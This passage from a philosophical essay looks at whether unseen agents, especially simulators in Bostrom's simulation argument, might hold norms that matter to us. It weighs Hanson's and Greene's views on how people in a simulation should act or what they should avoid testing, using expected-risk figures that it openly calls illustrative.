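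Not knowing which of two taboos is more likely also doesn't show that they are equally likely. Critch makes a similar point about his imagined poll of civilisations, where being unable to predict the majority is no reason to expect a split of exactly 50%. Someone who must assign a single probability to each taboo may still choose equal ones for lack of a better option. If they use ranges of probability instead, the two taboos may not cancel out, and the comparison may have no answer.

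A newcomer should therefore ask why a proposed taboo is likelier or more severe than its opposite. For most invented taboos, nobody can give a reason. Bostrom does give one for his claim about delay, which is that a host that cares about our region would have more influence here through a superintelligence. But an established host might not want a new rival, or might regard a careless attempt to build one as worse than none. The many-gods objection makes his claim a much less useful guide to what we should do, though it doesn't refute it.

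### Simulators who might end the simulation

The simulators in Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument are the best-known candidates for unobserved agents whose norms might matter to us. If advanced civilisations run huge numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, most people with experiences like ours live in simulations. With 1,000 simulated histories for every original one, someone who couldn't tell which kind they were living in should put the chance that it is simulated at about 99.9%. The argument doesn't rule out that civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, or choose not to run them.

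Simulators are in a stronger position than the people Marion met. They can presumably notice anything they want to, and they can end our world. We don't know what, if anything, they forbid.

*How to Live in a Simulation* (2001), by the economist Robin Hanson, considers simulators who resemble our own descendants and who may run small, short simulations for entertainment. Other things being equal, it advises anyone who might live in one to care less about the future and about distant people, since neither may exist. It also advises them to be entertaining and praiseworthy, and to keep famous people nearby happy, because the simulators may be playing those people themselves and may switch off the simulation when they stop enjoying it.

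This advice makes little difference unless the chance of such a simulation is substantial. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of living in one that ends before retirement should still value saving at 80% of what it would otherwise be worth. The opposite of the advice about being entertaining is also plausible, because simulators who study ordinary life might end a simulation that had become too eventful. Hanson's version has some support, since people already build a great many games, but they also build simulations for research.

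A wish to save the simulators computing could be a reason either to delay superintelligence or to hasten it. Bostrom notes that delay may reduce the computing needed if the simulation runs until a fixed date, but may increase it if the simulation runs until somebody builds superintelligence. Anyone acting on that wish would have to know which kind of simulation this was.

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020), the philosopher Preston Greene warns against experiments that could reveal that we live in a computer simulation. Physicists have suggested one such experiment, which would check the behaviour of very energetic cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid, as it might be in a computer model. In a newspaper article, Greene compared running these experiments to patients in a drug trial learning who is getting the placebo, which ruins the trial. If researchers created our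 world to study how an unsimulated civilisation develops, they might end it once we found out it was simulated.

A rough calculation shows why he takes this seriously. Suppose there is a 20% chance that we live in a simulation, a 10% chance that its purpose requires our ignorance, a 1% chance that the experiment would reveal the truth, and a 10% chance that the simulators would respond by ending the world. The combined probability is one in 50,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 160,000 deaths, more than most physics experiments could make up for.

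These figures are invented, and the last one is probably much too high. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that simulators could edit the memory of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and run that part again. Researchers who had invested heavily in a simulation would probably prefer either option to starting again. If they ended the world in only one such case in 10,000, the expected loss would fall to 160 deaths. Bostrom also mentions that simulators might be able to continue the lives of people who had died in a simulation, which would make the end of our world less bad.

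David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham give other replies in *Ancestor Simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes* (2022). Simulators may be just as interested in worlds that contain simulations as in worlds that don't. People in an unsimulated world might also run such experiments and wrongly conclude that they were living in a simulation, so simulators studying such a world would want to see what happens next. Most people would probably carry on much as before.

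Some simulators might instead end worlds whose inhabitants never investigate. They seem less likely than Greene's researchers, but not by enough that we can ignore them. If they were 10% less likely and just as dangerous, they would cancel nine tenths of the expected loss from investigating. Nobody can estimate either probability that closely, so we can't say how much of the loss would remain. The replies about editing and about the simulators' interests are more useful, because they apply to the researchers Greene describes.

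Greene also worries that we might one day run ancestor simulations of our own. Each would require more computing from our simulators, who might end our world to save resources. This risk depends less on guesses about motives, since simulators with almost any purpose have limited computing power. But they could instead run our world more slowly, and nobody inside would notice.
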